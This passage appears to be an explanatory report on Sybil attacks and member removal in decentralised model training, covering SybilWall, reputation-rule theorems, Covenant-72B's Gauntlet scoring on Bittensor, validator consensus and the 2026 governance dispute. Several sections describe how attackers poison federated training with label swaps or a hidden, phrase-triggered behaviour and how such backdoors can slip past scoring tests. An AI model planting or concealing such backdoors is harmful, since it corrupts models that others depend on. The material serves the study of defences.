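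Werthenbach and Pouwelse tested this with 99 honest parties on four image datasets, with very uneven data and at most eight neighbours per party. In the standard test, the attacker had 99 links to honest parties, an average of one per honest party. Because of the neighbour limit, it needed at least 13 Sybils to hold that many links. The attacker either swapped the labels of two classes or planted a hidden behaviour in the model.

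SybilWall resisted the label swap, as did some older methods. With four links per honest party, most methods failed, but SybilWall and FoolsGold seemed unaffected. SybilWall was the only method among the best in every test, though it did not always rank first. In a further test on handwritten digits, attackers with more links had less success, so they had little reason to add Sybils.

SybilWall mainly delayed the hidden behaviour. The attack's success rate kept rising over 1,450 rounds, though more slowly than with other methods. Werthenbach and Pouwelse suggest that honest parties stop training once accuracy levels off. Combining SybilWall with a median made the attack less successful but also lowered accuracy somewhat. SybilWall also can't stop a single attacker, and in the tests no one could join or leave during training.

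SybilWall may penalize honest parties with similar data more than FoolsGold does. It compares whole models instead of updates, because a party can't check which model its neighbour started from. Honest neighbours start each round from averages that partly overlap, which by itself makes their models more alike. If they also treat similar patients, they may be hard to tell from Sybils.

An attacker can again add noise to unimportant parameters, and can also train each Sybil separately from a different starting model. Werthenbach and Pouwelse assume that the attacker lacks the computing power for separate training, but acknowledge that a click farm, with its many devices, would have enough. The defence is therefore weakest against attackers who can also afford the machines to pass a probation.

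### Coming back under a new name

An attacker can also use its identities one after another. If new identities are easy to get, an ejected party can return under a new one. In FPPDL on a permissionless ledger, it would receive a new starting balance, so a free-rider could spend its tokens, wait for ejection and start again. PoCQ gives honest parties a reason to switch identities too. A children's hospital facing its third suspension would sit out 20 rounds under its old identity, but only five if it failed the test under a new one.

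Friedman and Resnick studied this problem as a game. In each round, members meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate. Two cooperators get one point each. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets two points, and the cooperator loses one. Two cheats get nothing. If names are permanent, everyone can cooperate with newcomers and punish only known cheats. This fails when members can freely take new names, because a cheat can return as a newcomer and nobody can punish it.

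The members can restore cooperation by imposing dues on newcomers: a newcomer cooperates, an established member sometimes cheats it, and nobody holds this against the established member. A member who cheats and returns under a new name then loses more than it gained by cheating. If a tenth of the members leave and are replaced each round, average payoffs are about 95 per cent of what full cooperation would give. The other 5 per cent is the social cost of cheap pseudonyms. Honest newcomers bear it because the members cannot tell them from cheats who have changed names.

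Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better than one in which newcomers accept worse treatment at first. Established members must expect to do sufficiently better than newcomers, or somebody will cheat and rejoin under a new identity. The least wasteful way to create this gap is to transfer something from newcomers to established members. BTARD's probation is wasteful by this standard because it transfers nothing to anyone.

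Members might instead distrust newcomers only if somebody cheated in the previous round. If 1,000 members each slip up 1 per cent of the time, about ten will do so every round, and newcomers will almost never be trusted. With ten members, about nine rounds in ten would pass without a lapse. A small federation could therefore trust most newcomers, unless a member cheated deliberately to make the others distrust them.

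### Which reputation rules resist Sybils

A reputation rule turns members' ratings of one another into scores. In Traupman's description, a rule is symmetric if relabeling the members doesn't change the scores, so only the pattern of ratings matters. Cheng and Friedman proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005) that no symmetric rule can stop members from improving their rank by creating Sybils.

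A member with a low score can create a false copy of every member and have the copies rate one another exactly as the originals do. The network then has two identical halves. A symmetric rule gives both halves the same scores, so the copy of the top-ranked member ties with the original. Because the attacker owns that copy, the attacker has moved from the bottom of the ranking to a tie for first place.

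*Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) lists a stronger version of the theorem, which holds even if an attacker can add only one identity instead of copying the whole network. PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them, is symmetric and therefore vulnerable.

The theorem does not apply to asymmetric rules, which calculate trust from one particular member's position. In a maximum-flow rule, trust flows outward from that member along the ratings, and each rating limits how much can pass. Suppose hospital A trusts only B, with a strength of 10, and B trusts the attacker with a strength of 3. Then at most 3 units can reach the attacker from A, no matter how many Sybils the attacker creates or how highly they rate one another.

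This limits each identity's score, but not how many identities can vote. If A calculates the flow to each Sybil separately, all 21 may score 3. To limit their combined influence, A has to make them share the same 3 units.

The attacker can still rise in the ranking by lowering other members' scores. Suppose A trusts the attacker with a strength of 3 and hospital C with 2, and the attacker passes 2 units on to C. C scores 4 and ranks above the attacker. If the attacker withdraws its rating of C, C drops to 2, below the attacker's 3. PathRank, which ranks members by the shortest chain of trust from A, avoids this because an attacker can cut only chains that run through it, and those lead to members who already rank below it. Loiseau lists PathRank as Sybil-proof for both scores and ranks.

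*Anduin* (2026) applies maximum flow to a marketplace for software agents. An unfamiliar seller's score can't exceed the total amount the buyer has already settled with sellers it knows, and an attacker can't change that total. However, several sellers may reach that limit, and the buyer then can't rank them.

Other defences look for groups of identities with few links to the honest network. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* cites work showing that attackers can defeat some of these defences by joining at the edge of the network. A small clinic with one partner is also at the edge, so a stricter test might well mistake it for a Sybil.

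FPPDL combines personal credibility lists with an ejection rule that counts every report equally. Sybils can distort the lists by outvoting honest parties on the labels. Because the ejection rule weights all reports the same, it loses whatever protection the lists offer. Buyers in FPPDL could rely on their own lists alone, but hospitals that train one shared model have to agree on a single list of members. Personal scores can't produce that list unless the hospitals first agree on whose scores to start from.

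## Covenant-72B: scoring strangers on the Bittensor network

Bittensor, a permissionless network with its own blockchain, settles whose judgement counts by stake: the more tokens stand behind a validator, the more its scores count. In September 2025 an organisation called Covenant AI began using the network to train a language model with 72 billion parameters, and it published the results in March 2026 as *Covenant-72B*. (A month later it left Bittensor in a dispute over who controls the network, which The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* describes.)

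The parties trained on public web text, with some more carefully chosen material at the end. They had no private data to protect, so this differed from federated learning among the ten hospitals. A validator could therefore test any update on text that everyone can read, whereas PoCQ's validators judge an update by its size and direction. Honest parties also looked much alike, since they all drew on the same collection.

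Because the data was public, validators could have recomputed updates and compared hashes, as in BTARD. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) chose a different approach in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* because they want parties to be free to improve on the standard recipe, for example by processing more text than required. Validators comparing hashes would treat such a party as a cheat. Their scoring system, Gauntlet, instead tests whether an update helps the model. They first used it to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters, and Covenant AI then adapted it for Covenant-72B.

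Anyone could join without approval, but being competitive required at least eight NVIDIA B200 processors, which are expensive data-centre chips. *Covenant-72B* describes its count of 70 different participants as a minimum because it counted places on the network, and a place can change hands. But one owner can also hold several places, so there may have been fewer than 70 separate actors.

### One round of training

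All parties start a round with the same model, and each trains its copy for 20 minutes on text assigned to it.

The resulting update is a list of 72 billion numbers, which would take too long to send over an ordinary internet connection, so the party keeps only the 64 largest entries in every block of 4,096 and rounds each to 2 bits. Recording each entry's position takes another 12 bits, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of the 131,072 bits needed for 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each. This makes the update about 146 times smaller. The party carries over most of what it left out to the next round.

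Each party uploads its update to its own cloud storage and publishes the location and a key for reading it on the blockchain. A validator selects up to 20 updates, and all parties download these, average them and apply the result to their copies of the model.

Before averaging, the system scales the updates relative to their median size, so that no party can dominate the average with a huge update. Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, a guide to the earlier project, reports that an attacker disrupted all the training on Christmas Day by sending very large values, and that the developers spent 48 hours fixing the problem.

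### How a validator scores an update

The main test measures the model's loss, a number that is higher the worse the model predicts a text. The validator measures the loss on a random sample of training text, adds a scaled-down version of the update to the model, and measures it again:

loss score = loss(model) − loss(model + β × update)

Here β is smaller than the step size used in training, which makes the result less noisy. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the update scores 0.002. A harmful update gets a negative score.

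These scores vary a lot between rounds, even for a party that does nothing differently, and the validator can't test every party each round (in the earlier run, it tested five). It therefore ranks the parties it has just tested and uses the ranking to update their ratings in OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. A party's rating rises when it ranks above others, much as a chess player's rises after a win.

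A party could earn a good rating by copying somebody else's update, since all updates are readable. To catch copiers, the validator computes a second loss score on the text it assigned to that party. An update normally helps most on the text that produced it. The validator records +1 if the update helped more on the assigned text than on the random text, and −1 if it helped less, and keeps a running average:

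new average = γ × old average + (1 − γ) × (+1 or −1)

An honest party's average rises towards 1. A copier's update has no special connection with its assigned text, so its results are like coin tosses and its average fluctuates around zero. With γ = 0.9, for example, that average would be above 0.1 about a third of the time.

The test may also miss a party that registers twice and trains once on a mix of its two assigned texts. The party could submit the result under both names, and each copy would probably help more on its assigned text than on random text.

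The validator also runs checks that need less computation, which lets it cover more parties. It checks that an update arrived on time and in the right format, and that the sender's model is still synchronized with its own. To make the synchronization check possible, each party also sends a few of its model's parameters. In the earlier run, every step moved each parameter by the same fixed amount, so the validator could estimate how many steps behind a party was, and it tolerated a lag of three. Each failed check multiplies the party's running average by 0.75. After five failures, less than a quarter of it remains, so a party can't build up a good rating and then keep it after switching off its machines.

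The final score is the running average times the rating. The validator turns the scores into shares of the payment:

share of party p = (score_p − lowest score)² / (the sum of the same squares over all parties)

Squaring the scores is meant to discourage Sybils. Suppose that scores, measured from the lowest one, are proportional to computing power. A party that runs ten processors under one name then counts for 10² = 100, while ten names with one processor each count for only 10 in total. But if each half of a split operation scored more than 71 per cent of the whole's score, the two halves would together count for more than the whole, because 2 × 0.71² is just over 1. Splitting also gives a party more influence over the model, since every selected update gets the same weight in the average.

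### Who is left out

On average, 24.4 parties submitted updates in each round, and 16.9 of them contributed to the model. The validator left out the others because they failed a check, scored too low or seemed to have copied. The system attracts slightly more parties than it needs so that another can immediately replace one that drops out.

A party left out of one round can return in a later one if its score improves, and neither Lidin and colleagues nor *Covenant-72B* describes a permanent ban. BTARD bans a party for one false hash, whereas in Gauntlet one bad update only lowers the party's score. This leniency is reasonable because Gauntlet's test is noisy, but it also lets an attacker try again.

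The rules became stricter during the run. A code change that the developer joellidin merged in November 2025 cut the permitted lag from three steps to two and gave a final score of zero to any party whose running average was below 0.10. It also revised the penalties for parties with repeated negative loss scores, which could include exclusion. The validator now skips these penalties if the party ranked fifth in that round also has a negative score, since the problem then probably lies with the whole network. This sensibly protects against wrongful exclusion, and none of the designs discussed earlier has quite the same protection. But attackers who could push the fifth-ranked party's score below zero would also escape the penalties.

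A party can also lose its place on the network. Bittensor consists of "subnets", each devoted to one task, and *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) gives a limit of 256 participants per subnet. According to Learn Bittensor, parties that ran only the standard software in the earlier project performed too poorly to keep their places. Places depend on performance, so an honest party can lose its place for being slow, unlike under FPPDL's ejection rule. It can presumably register again, since registration needs no approval.

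A patient attacker could still get past Gauntlet because its main test, like FDPDDL's accuracy test, could miss a hidden behaviour, such as one that appears only after a certain phrase. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet may miss some malicious behaviour and that a party can do damage before its score falls. In their simulations, Gauntlet correctly ranked a party that processed twice as much text as the standard one and a party that was three steps behind, but neither was trying to cheat.

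### What the run produced

The parties trained the model on about 1.1 trillion word fragments. This figure is an estimate, because a validator sees only the updates and can't count how much text went into them. (Unlike the reported counts in federated averaging, it doesn't affect a party's weight.)

*Covenant-72B* compares the model with two others of similar size from ordinary data centres, and with INTELLECT-1, a smaller model that approved contributors trained over the internet. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

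| | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B | K2 | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 70 billion | 65 billion | 10 billion |
| Word fragments | 1.1 trillion | 2 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 32.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 44.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 80.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 75.9 | 80.4 | 76.4 | 63.3 |

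Covenant-72B did about as well as the two data-centre models, though the comparison isn't strict because the models were trained on different texts with different methods. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, notes that LLaMA 2 dates from 2023. He estimates that the training run used about 160 chips at a time, while developers of leading models use tens or hundreds of thousands.

The results show that paid strangers can train a large model without ruining it. They are weaker evidence of how well Gauntlet resists attack, since nobody knows how many parties tried to cheat or what would have happened without the scoring.

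A later contest suggests that participants look for loopholes. Covenant AI invited them to compete at making the training code more efficient, and TAO Daily's *Covenant AI’s TGIF Recap* reports that they "broke" the first version within a day. The recap's review of the 72B run found that hardware costs and token prices had left participants little room to optimise, and that their performance had stopped improving.

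### Combining the validators' scores

Several validators can score the same parties, and they may disagree or favour their friends. Bittensor combines their scores by a rule called Yuma Consensus. Each validator divides a total score of 1 among the parties. For each party, the blockchain then finds a benchmark, which is the highest score w such that validators with at least half of the stake gave the party w or more. It cuts any score above the benchmark down to it and adds up the results:

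total for party j = the sum over all validators i of stake_i × min(score_ij, benchmark_j)

A party's payment is proportional to its total.

Suppose validators A, B and C hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the stake. They score three parties, X, Y and F, and F is a friend of C. An honest validator would give them 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, but C gives them 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90.

Only C, with 20 per cent of the stake, supports a score above 0.10 for F, so the benchmark for F is 0.10 and C's score of 0.90 is cut to 0.10. This gives F a total of 0.10, while X and Y each get 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.37. F receives 0.10 / 0.84, or about 12 per cent of the payment, instead of the 26 per cent it would have received without the cut. This is still slightly more than the 10 per cent it would receive under honest scoring, because C's low scores for X and Y count in full.

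The result changes abruptly when the dishonest validator holds half of the stake:

| Validator that favours F | F's share of the payment |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| C, with 20% of the stake | 12% |
| B, with 30% | 13% |
| A, with 50% | 50% |
| A, if it had 51% | 84% |

With exactly 50 per cent, A can set the benchmark for F at 0.90, but B and C together can still keep the benchmarks for X and Y at 0.45. With 51 per cent, A also controls those benchmarks, and the rule cuts B and C's honest scores for X and Y to 0.05, just as it would cut inflated scores.

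Validators earn tokens too. Each score gives a validator a share in that party's success, called a bond, and the validator's income is the sum over all parties of its bond times the party's payment. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* gives the formula for a new bond:

bond of validator i in party j = stake_i × s_ij / (the sum of stake_k × s_kj over all validators k)

Here s_ij is the validator's score. A penalty setting, β (unrelated to the β in the loss test), lowers it some or all of the way to the benchmark. In the first round of the example, C would earn 20 per cent of the validators' income if it scored honestly. If it scored dishonestly, it would earn 10.6 per cent with no penalty and 4.8 per cent with the full penalty, and F's bribe would have to cover C's loss. In later rounds, each new bond counts for only 10 per cent and the previous bond for 90, so a validator that turns dishonest loses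 its income gradually.

Under these formulas, C loses income but keeps its whole stake, even though Lidin and colleagues describe stake as tokens at risk. DICE, by contrast, confiscates part of the deposit.

Under the basic rules, 41 per cent of a subnet's newly created tokens go to the parties that do the work, 41 per cent to the validators and those who back them, and 18 per cent to the subnet's owner. During the 72B run, though, the project destroyed half of the tokens meant for the parties, according to TAO Daily's *Why is Templar (SN3) Currently Burning 95% to 100% of Miner Emissions?*.

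Because validators can stake what they earn, a coalition that earns more than its share of the stake gains voting power over time. Bittensor simulated this with 64 validators and a coalition holding 40 per cent of the stake. If all honest validators gave identical scores, they could keep their 60 per cent as long as honest parties did 60 per cent of the useful work. If their scores varied by 20 per cent around the average, honest parties had to do 67 per cent of the work, and at 40 per cent variation, 73 per cent. Ordinary disagreement makes favouritism harder to detect, so an honest majority of the stake is necessary but not always sufficient.

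### Who picks the updates

Yuma Consensus determines who gets paid, but in the earlier run it did not determine whose updates went into the model. Lidin and colleagues write that, for simplicity, the validator with the most stake supplied the list of selected updates. It also kept the saved copies of the model that newcomers start from. They say later versions could decentralise both tasks.

The larger run seems to have worked much the same way. Covenant AI's progress report, *Checkpoint-One*, says that the validator with the largest stake "or the most trustworthy one" keeps the saved copies. *Covenant-72B* describes "the validator" choosing the updates and doesn't say how many validators there were. Other validators may well have scored the parties for payment, but there is no evidence that several had to agree before an update entered the model.

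A validator can therefore control the model with much less than half of the stake. If three validators held 34, 33 and 33 per cent, the first could put a friend's update on the list every time. The other two could reduce the friend's payment but couldn't keep the update out. The parties can average a different set of updates, but their models would then differ from the validator's and fail the synchronisation check.

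The arrangement also brings back single points of failure, one of the reasons people wanted to replace the central server. During the 72B run, the validator sometimes ran out of memory or became otherwise unstable, which could leave participants out of sync through no fault of their own. All updates also passed through the storage of one company, Cloudflare.

Unlike a hospital federation's server, this validator uses text and updates that are open to everyone, so a rival validator could repeat the loss tests and show that a friend's update didn't deserve its place. There seems to be no rule for what happens after a rival shows this.

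### Validators that copy scores

Testing updates to a 72-billion-parameter model takes a lot of computation, and a validator can avoid this work by copying the scores that others have published. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* explains that large copiers used to earn more per token than any single honest validator.

The rule rewards agreement. Suppose three honest validators with equal stakes score a party at 0.30, 0.34 and 0.38. The benchmark is 0.34, so the third validator loses the excess, and the first has a smaller bond than it could have had. A copier that works out the benchmark from public scores and submits 0.34 avoids both losses without testing anything. Copiers can therefore offer better returns to token holders, who may lend their stake to any validator for a share of its income.

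If most validators copied scores from others, only a few would do any testing. The blockchain would still show broad agreement, with a valid signature on every score, so any mistake or favouritism in the original scores would appear to have wide support.

To counter copying, Bittensor encrypts the scores for a set period and then reveals them automatically. A copier can use only old scores, which will be far from the benchmark if the parties' performance has since changed. Bittensor concedes that nothing can prevent copying if the rankings hardly change. *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying*, an August 2025 article in TAO Daily, quotes a staking company as saying the difference in returns is now negligible, but the company was promoting its own service, which avoids copiers.

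Encryption may help less in a project like Covenant-72B. Every party needs to know which updates to average, so the list of selected updates has to be available each round, even while the scores are secret. A copier could give high scores to the parties on the list and probably come fairly close to the benchmark.

### Who holds the stake

Since the rule assumes an honest majority of the stake, it matters how many holders make up that majority. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analysed daily records from 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025, covering more than 121,000 wallets. In the median subnet, the richest 1 per cent of wallets held about 90 per cent of the stake. In over half the subnets, fewer than 1 per cent of wallets were enough for a 51 per cent majority.

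These figures partly reflect the many wallets belonging to parties that do the training or other work and need little stake. Among validators alone, the richest 1 per cent held about 66 per cent of the stake in the median subnet, a lower share but still more than enough to control the payments. Wallets also don't correspond exactly to people, because one person can own several, and a validator's stake may include tokens from many backers, who could move them elsewhere if the validator misbehaved.

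Concentration was lower in older subnets and in those with more wallets. The data end the day before Bittensor made a major change to its token system, and seven months before the 72B run started, so they don't show who held the stake during that run. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI, but anyone can check their figures against the public blockchain.

Lui and Sun also found that payments followed stake more closely than performance. Among the parties that do the work, the correlation between stake and payment was 0.5 to 0.8 in most subnets, while that between validators' trust in a party and its payment was only 0.1 to 0.3. They conclude that stake drives earnings. This is certainly true for validators, because their stake is part of the formula. But a working party's own stake doesn't appear in the formula for its payment, so the correlation may instead arise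 because parties that earn a lot of tokens have more to stake.

To make a takeover harder, Lui and Sun propose ignoring any stake above that held by the wallet at the 88th percentile. When they applied this cap to past data, the share of wallets needed for a majority rose from between 1 and 2 per cent to about 20 per cent. But the data come from a time when nobody had a reason to avoid the cap. The cap would reward large holders for splitting their tokens among many wallets, as would making votes equal to the square root of stake.

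## Who sets and changes the removal rule

People make the decisions behind every removal rule. They choose the threshold, decide who may vote and how much each vote counts, and later change the software that applies the rule. They also decide whether an ejected party gets a hearing and whether it can return. For example, somebody would have to write the cap that Lui and Sun propose into Bittensor's software, and somebody would have to approve the upgrade.

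In most of the designs above, the designers or one privileged participant, such as the requester in DICE, make these decisions. An honest majority can protect a party from false votes, but not from a bad rule that the majority can't change.

### A threshold that picks its own voters

Lyu and colleagues let the parties in FPPDL set the removal threshold, but they say only that the majority should agree on it. This is circular, because the threshold determines who stays in the credible set, and so who counts toward the majority.

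Suppose five general hospitals and four specialist hospitals want to train a model together. A strict threshold would eject the four specialists, and a lenient one would keep all nine. The specialists and one general hospital that shares patients with them want the lenient threshold, while the other four general hospitals want the strict one.

| Threshold at the start | Members left to vote | Votes for lenient | Votes for strict |
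|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Strict | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Each threshold has the support of most of the members it admits. The hospitals and their preferences are the same in both rows, so the outcome depends only on which threshold was set first. Requiring a two-thirds vote for changes would make the initial threshold even more important, since neither group could then get enough votes to change it.

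The hospitals could vote on the rule before the first labelling test and let the same nine vote on any later change, including any that have since been removed. They would probably choose more carefully then, because none of them would know for certain whether the rule would remove it. But somebody still has to decide who the original nine are. If anyone may sign up, an attacker can register under 21 names and set the threshold. The first list of voters therefore has to come from outside the voting rule, from a signed agreement, a group of founders or whoever wrote the software.

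### Who could upgrade Bittensor

In Bittensor, the owner of each subnet maintains the software that scores the subnet's participants, so Covenant AI largely decided how its own contributors could lose their places. The people who control the shared blockchain decide how the network divides new tokens among the subnets.

In February 2026, Bittensor said this control rested with the "Triumvirate", three developers appointed by the Opentensor Foundation, which built the network. Any two of them could use "sudo", a privilege that allowed them to replace the blockchain's software. The foundation also directly controlled the machines that added new blocks.

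The December 2024 version of Bittensor's *Governance* described a second check, in which a Senate of leading validators had to approve the Triumvirate's proposals by a majority. One of the insiders quoted in The Tao Daily's *Is Bittensor Actually Decentralized?* called the Senate less effective than it should be. By mid-2026 the developers had removed the Senate's code, and *Governance* stated that the network had no on-chain voting.

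Jacob Steeves, the network's co-founder, gave up his post as the foundation's chief executive in February 2026. The Tao Daily's *Const Follows the Satoshi Arc, Steps Down as CEO of OpenTensor Foundation* quotes him as saying that "not much will change", since he would go on writing the blockchain's code, but without the same legal authority. ("Const" is Steeves's nickname.)

### The dispute of April 2026

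Covenant AI ran three subnets, which handled the first stage of training, computing power and the later stages of training. On 9 April its founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. In a statement quoted by The Block, Dare called the promise that no single entity controls the network "a lie". He wrote that Steeves controlled the Triumvirate, deployed changes "without process and without consensus", and had punished Covenant AI in four ways.

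Steeves answered the four charges the next day, as The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports:

| Dare's allegation | Steeves's answer | What anyone can check on the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Steeves suspended payments to the three subnets | He has no power to do that. He sold some of their tokens, which affects payments as anybody's sale would | The payments, the sales and any command that switched payments off |
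| He took away Covenant AI's power to moderate its own channels | He stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism for a time, then restored the ability | Nothing, because the channels were on Discord, a chat service |
| He declared its infrastructure obsolete on his own authority | He isn't sure what this refers to | Probably nothing |
| He sold tokens visibly, during conflicts, to apply pressure | He sold less than 1 per cent of what he had invested in the teams, and can't avoid being visible | The size and timing of the sales, but not the motive |

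Steeves confirms that he sold tokens and restricted Dare's moderation. He and Dare dispute the scale, the reason, and whether Steeves had any power that an ordinary token holder lacks.

The charge about payments is the most serious, and the answer depends on what "suspend" means. Bittensor supports each subnet by adding TAO, the network's main token, to a pool where people trade the subnet's own tokens. From November 2025 to June 2026, according to Bittensor's *Emission*, a subnet's share of new TAO depended on how much TAO investors moved into it minus how much they took out. The network averaged these net flows with a half-life of 30 days and counted a negative average as zero, according to Taostats' *tao flow*.

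Under this rule, a large holder could cut off a subnet's supply of new TAO just by selling. Suppose a subnet has an average inflow of 100 TAO a day. With a half-life of 30 days, the latest day has a weight of about 2.3 per cent in the average, so a net outflow of roughly 4,300 TAO in one day would bring the average down to zero. The subnet would then receive no new TAO until buyers returned. Its participants would still earn the subnet's own tokens, but there would be less TAO to exchange them for.

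Steeves's denial may therefore be literally true even if his sales reduced the payments. He also said he sold because the three subnets weren't running and were destroying nearly all the tokens meant for their participants.

Payments can also stop without any sale. Validators have sometimes punished a subnet's owner by scoring the subnet so that its tokens are destroyed instead of paid out. The Triumvirate could also install software that pays a particular subnet nothing, though one keyholder couldn't do this alone. If the other keyholders signed whatever Steeves sent them, he in effect had the power he denied having. The Block reports that he did not respond to the claim that he controlled the Triumvirate.

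Tao Papers, a website launched on the day of Dare's announcement, published what it presented as evidence of that control. According to Unchained, the site claims that Steeves's infrastructure proposed 38 of 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026, signed them first and deployed them, and that the other two signers signed within minutes, without public discussion.

The ledger shows which keys signed an upgrade and when, but not who controls a key or a machine, so the central claim remains an allegation. The other signers may have signed quickly because they didn't read the upgrades, or because they had reviewed the code beforehand. It would also be normal for one engineer to handle most of a project's releases.

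Steeves himself provided better evidence about who was in charge. In a June essay, summarised in The Tao Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Roadmap to a 1,000-Year Intelligence Federation*, he acknowledged that he decides the network's core direction with a small group of trusted engineers, and argued that AI moves too fast for democratic decisions. His admission supports Dare's general complaint about control, but does not show that Steeves used that control to punish Covenant AI.

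Dare's conduct also drew criticism. The Tao Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* describes ledger records showing that about 37,000 TAO, worth roughly $10 million, left the subnets from his wallets within hours of the announcement. TAO fell by about 15 per cent, and some estimates put the losses across subnet tokens at more than $300 million. The owner of another subnet said that Steeves had built the first versions of two of the three subnets and handed them to Dare. The profitable exit gives Dare a motive to justify leaving, but he would also have had good reason to sell if he believed his accusations.

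The Tao Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit* reports that several prominent subnet owners rejected Dare's account. These owners knew the people involved, but their income depends on the network and its reputation. Cutler (2026), in *IN BRIEF*, reports that Astrid Intelligence, a company invested in Bittensor, argued that the network's continued operation showed that no single participant could disrupt it. This partly answers the fear that Bittensor depended on Covenant AI, but it doesn't show whether the keyholders could disrupt the network, because they weren't the ones who left.

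### What Bittensor has changed since

Steeves first wanted to revive the three subnets. In The Tao Daily's *I'm Not Upset or Afraid*, an interview given shortly after the exit, he talked about finding developers from the old team and moving stake to their keys so they could run the validation. Anyone with enough tokens could do the same without special privileges, so a large holder can have a big say in who judges a subnet's participants.

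A more lasting change came in July 2026, when an upgrade made the ownership of a subnet open to challenge. Arbos (2026), in *The V431 Upgrade*, explains the mechanism, called conviction. Anyone can lock up a subnet's tokens in support of a chosen account, and the account's conviction grows with time. For a permanent lock,

conviction = locked tokens × (1 − e^(−t/43))

where t is the time in days. After 43 days the conviction is about 63 per cent of the locked amount, and after 86 days about 86 per cent. The owner's own locks count in full immediately. If a subnet was more than a year old and total conviction exceeded 10 per cent of its tokens, the account with the most conviction became the owner.

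If an owner has locked 12 per cent of the tokens and a challenger locks 15, the challenger's lock counts as 9.5 per cent after 43 days and overtakes the owner's after about 69. The owner can see this coming and lock more tokens, and investors can see if an owner starts to withdraw. But a takeover doesn't require anyone to accuse the owner of anything, so a rich rival could take a subnet from a team that runs it well. The new owner would then control the software that decides which participants earn and which drop out.

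Bittensor's *Releases* lists two upgrades in August that changed the threshold. The first changed which tokens counted. The second required a single account to reach 18 per cent, with the stated purpose of making a takeover cost more than it had before either upgrade. A challenger that locked 20 per cent of the eligible tokens would now need about 99 days. The new rule may well be better, but an investor who had planned a takeover in July faced different conditions by September, and the three keyholders were still the ones who could change them.

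Bittensor has at least made upgrades easier to inspect. According to Rao Foundation's *Runtime 452 (proposed)*, an August release note, an upgrade needs one approval from the automated system that builds the software and another from the Triumvirate. Anyone can build the same version from the published code and check that it matches the proposed upgrade byte for byte. This guards against a keyholder substituting something different from what the developers published. But it doesn't give the people affected by an upgrade any say in it, and the automated system doesn't judge whether the change is wise.

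A new voting system is meant to give some of them that say. Its design was under way before the dispute, as The Tao Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input* reported in February. A 19 June draft of Bittensor's *Governance* said the system would go live on 24 June. But Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, updated in August, still described it as not deployed, and the release list had no entry for it in November. The published record therefore suggests that the Triumvirate still controls upgrades.

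Under the plan, a group of up to 20 approved proposers could suggest a change, and two of the three Triumvirate members would have to accept it within seven days. Up to 32 reviewers would then have between one and two days to object. Half of them would be the accounts with the most stake, and half would be the owners of the subnets with the highest token prices. The change would take effect unless 51 per cent of the reviewers voted against it, and those who did not vote would be counted as consenting.

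The reviewers have less power than they did in the February proposal. A simple majority of either group could then have stopped a change, so nine of the 16 subnet owners would have been enough. Stopping a change would now take 17 of the 32 reviewers. All 16 subnet owners could object to an upgrade that cut their payments and still lose if no validator joined them.

The plan freezes the list of reviewers when a review begins, so nobody can change the electorate during a vote. That avoids one part of the circularity in FPPDL, but another part remains in how the Triumvirate's members are replaced. They would change only through the same procedure, which two of them must approve first, so any two who acted together could replace the third and block their own replacement. The February proposal let each group of reviewers replace one member every six months, but the August plan has no such provision.

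The proposers may also gain the power to vote to disable payments to subnets that clearly abuse the system, according to The Tao Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*, from May. Someone would have to decide what counts as clear abuse. In his June essay, Steeves described one group of people who respond to upgrades as bad actors who use decentralisation as a shield because an upgrade threatens their income, and he doesn't listen to them. But a subnet owner with a genuine grievance may look much the same, since an unfair upgrade would threaten the owner's income too.

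Steeves estimated in June that he could give up the keys within about 18 months. Until then, a very small group controls Bittensor's rules, although participation is open and the ledger is public.

### Swarm Learning: members by agreement

Hospitals would more likely choose a permissioned network. Warnat-Herresthal, Schultze and colleagues (2021) describe one with no central server in *Swarm Learning for decentralized and confidential clinical machine learning*. In each round, the network selects one of the participating machines to combine the others' parameters.

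Before any machine joins, the organisations meet to settle the legal and operating terms, such as how they will share parameters and how often they will combine them. Each authorised machine then registers with a smart contract, which records where the others can download its parameters. Hewlett Packard Enterprise supplies the software, so members depend on the company for upgrades, though a hospital can decline to install one.

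Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues tested the system on gene-activity profiles from more than 16,400 blood samples and on more than 95,000 chest X-rays. The shared models detected diseases such as leukaemia, tuberculosis and COVID-19 better than models trained at single sites. In most of these tests, the researchers divided existing datasets among the machines, so no member had a reason to expel another.

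The paper describes how members join but gives no procedure for removing them. Whoever issues credentials can presumably remove a member by cancelling theirs, so the founders need to state who may do this, and on what grounds, in the agreement they sign before training starts.

Unlike a vote such as FPPDL's, which can only keep or remove a participant, a legal contract of this kind (as opposed to a smart contract) can require the accusers to give reasons, allow the accused 30 days to answer, and settle who keeps the model if somebody leaves. It can also provide for compensation if the accusation turns out to be false.

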